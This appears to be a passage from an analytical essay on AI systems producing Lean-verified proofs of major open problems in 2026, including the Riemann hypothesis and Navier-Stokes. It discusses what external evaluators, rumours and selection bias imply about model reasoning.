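Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. They then considered chaining constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates some multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand of them. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians, and writes that "Claude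 far outpaced me near the finish line".

Early in this search, an expert judged ideas and chose the direction, so the search had a highly skilled external evaluator. The pair also had new outside material, a related result that OpenAI had just announced. Alpöge's timeline starts with that result on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

Human judgement probably guided the later stages less, because Alpöge had a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. By then, Claude's judgement or error messages from Lean must have guided more of the work. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because Alpöge released the finished Lean code with a short note and a rough timeline but has not published the exchanges with Claude.

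The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked four things:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
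- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Comparing the statements matters because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. To guard against errors in the checkers, the communities included two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. All this checking began after the release, so none of it helped to find the proof.

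Most mathematicians learned little from the certificate about whether the hypothesis is true, because they already believed it. Someone who had given it a 99% chance gained about 0.015 bits of information. Most of the value lies in the argument, which few people can use yet. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second version still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

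Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prize the problem partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is too early to say whether this proof contains either. By 25 November there was a Lean version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. The length of a proof is therefore a poor guide to how many ideas it contains.

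### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. A group of 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

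Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's figures that the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. Lean's error messages would have guided that translation, but the agents had already found the argument.

During the search the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, a Chinese news article, describes the run as a complete loop of construction, correction and verification. This suggests that work was checked throughout the search, but the checking could have been agents criticising one another or programs testing a calculation. An agent that rejects another agent's lemma is still an internal evaluator if both run on the same model, however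 many copies take part.

The proof is hard to reconcile with Harth's guess in early 2025 that models could manage about four consecutive steps of reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how far a single chain can go, because although the average agent wrote 13 million tokens, it could also read what thousands of other agents had found, and the group could abandon a failing line of work without losing the rest.

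People chose the problem, built the system and directed it. They also had valuable outside information, because OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a large reward. The company later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had worked on related problems for almost a year. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

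A rumour that a problem has been solved can help a search even though it contains no mathematics. A team that has heard the rumour will keep trying longer than a team that thinks current methods have a 5% chance of solving the problem. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is sometimes enough for others to find it.

### Proofs that ran ahead of their readers

Two more proofs came from theoretical computer science. One concerns square tables of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger tables, both are long sums of the same products, with different signs. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but permanents are much harder to calculate if VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, is true.

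Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on 23 November. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n\times n$ table by additions and multiplications takes at least

$$\exp\!\big(c\,(\log n)^{4/3}\big)$$

operations for some positive constant $c$. Any polynomial $n^k$ equals $\exp(k\log n)$, which is eventually smaller, because $(\log n)^{4/3}$ outgrows every multiple of $\log n$. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3, so its bound is slightly weaker.

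Aaronson found the two proofs similar at first reading. Both compress a calculation in some way and finish with diagonalization, a technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The similarity suggests that the result was within reach of current models and that neither company just got lucky. But the companies may not have worked independently, given that a rumour had set off the Navier–Stokes effort.

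Both proofs come with Lean code, which certifies them. Aaronson describes the finished arguments but not the searches, so we can't tell from his account what judged the models' steps or how much people guided them. The results raised his confidence in the related conjecture P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. This is a small example of usable information, because the results already followed from the axioms, but a well-informed reader still learned something from them.

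The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard. OpenAI released a proof of it on 6 October, among hundreds of other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, gave a first reaction in messages on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. But the proof introduced a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes that specialists use. A code here stores a message with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect damage.

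If nobody understood the proof when it was released, human experts probably didn't judge its individual steps during the search. The remaining candidates are the model's own judgement, Lean and other programs, but the accounts of the proof don't show which of these were used. Moshkovitz's reaction is also relevant to whether models can invent new concepts, which Harth had distinguished from success on checkable problems. A construction that surprises a specialist is good evidence that a model can invent something, although Moshkovitz's reaction was a first-day impression.

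People checked another result that Aaronson describes. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first deterministic method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, which had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified and simplified the argument themselves.

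This is perhaps the closest of the mathematical results here to an unaided reasoning chain. The researchers report that their careful verification came after the ideas, so it can't have steered the search. But they chose the problem and decided that this output was worth their time, and a model with access to tools could have tested its method on small networks along the way.

### What a fixed set of problems could show

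The mathematical cases are successes that people chose to announce, so a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds. Suppose researchers gave a model 50 unpublished physics calculations, each with a definite answer, and it got 49 right. The score would show that the model is reliable on such problems, but not whether it made very few mistakes or corrected most of the ones it made.

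The answer key could also contain a physicist's mistake. A correct chain for that problem would then not match the key, and using the key to guide the model would push it away from the right answer.

How much such a test would show about closed chains depends on the model's tools. A model that can run programs can compare its formula with a numerical calculation, which is an outside check. Without tools, it can still check its own work. For example, the time a pendulum takes to swing is proportional to √(L/g), where L is its length and g is gravitational acceleration. This expression has units of seconds, but the inverted version, √(g/L), does not, so a solver who checks the units will catch the mistake. Physics offers many such checks that need only the question and the working.

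Physics calculations with a known method are also closer to execution tasks than the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where nobody knew which method would work.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

Forecasting differs from mathematics because the evidence available today doesn't determine what will happen next month. The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI forecasters with professional human ones.

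A bot that searches the news before it answers receives new evidence, so its chain is not closed. If a team of bots tied with a team of professional forecasters, the tie would not show that the bots' chains had created information about the future. The professionals read the news too, so public evidence limits how well either team can do. Both teams could be close to that limit or equally far short of it.

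If the bots' scores improved from one year to the next, the cause could be better reasoning, better news searches, or a better way of combining their forecasts. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experimenter could give every bot the same fixed set of articles and vary only how long it reasons. Any gain would be a gain in usable information, because the evidence would be the same. Outcomes show how accurate each forecast was, but only after it is final. They can help with later questions, for instance by showing which bots to include when combining forecasts.

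### Missing failures and missing comparisons

The proofs refute the strongest version of the claim that a model's reasoning can't produce anything new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had in October 2026 was available to download in November. But testing whether an evaluator was necessary would require a second run of the same system without one, and none of these accounts reports such a run.

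Failures are also hard to count. If a company tries 1,000 problems, solves 20 and announces only those, every published attempt is a success although the true rate is 2%. The Navier–Stokes announcement is unusually informative about the attempts behind a result. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, of which about 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open for another two months. Claude's August search, which included 650 failed ideas, also gives some idea of how much unsuccessful work can lie behind a result.

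A direct test would give the same open problems to several versions of one system. One version could use Lean and other programs throughout, one could use them only for a final check, and one would have no tools but could criticise its own work. The experimenters would have to choose the problems in advance and report every failure. They could not reuse the Riemann hypothesis or the other problems solved in 2026, because later models may have the published proofs in their training data, and even a model trained without them could benefit from the information that a proof exists.
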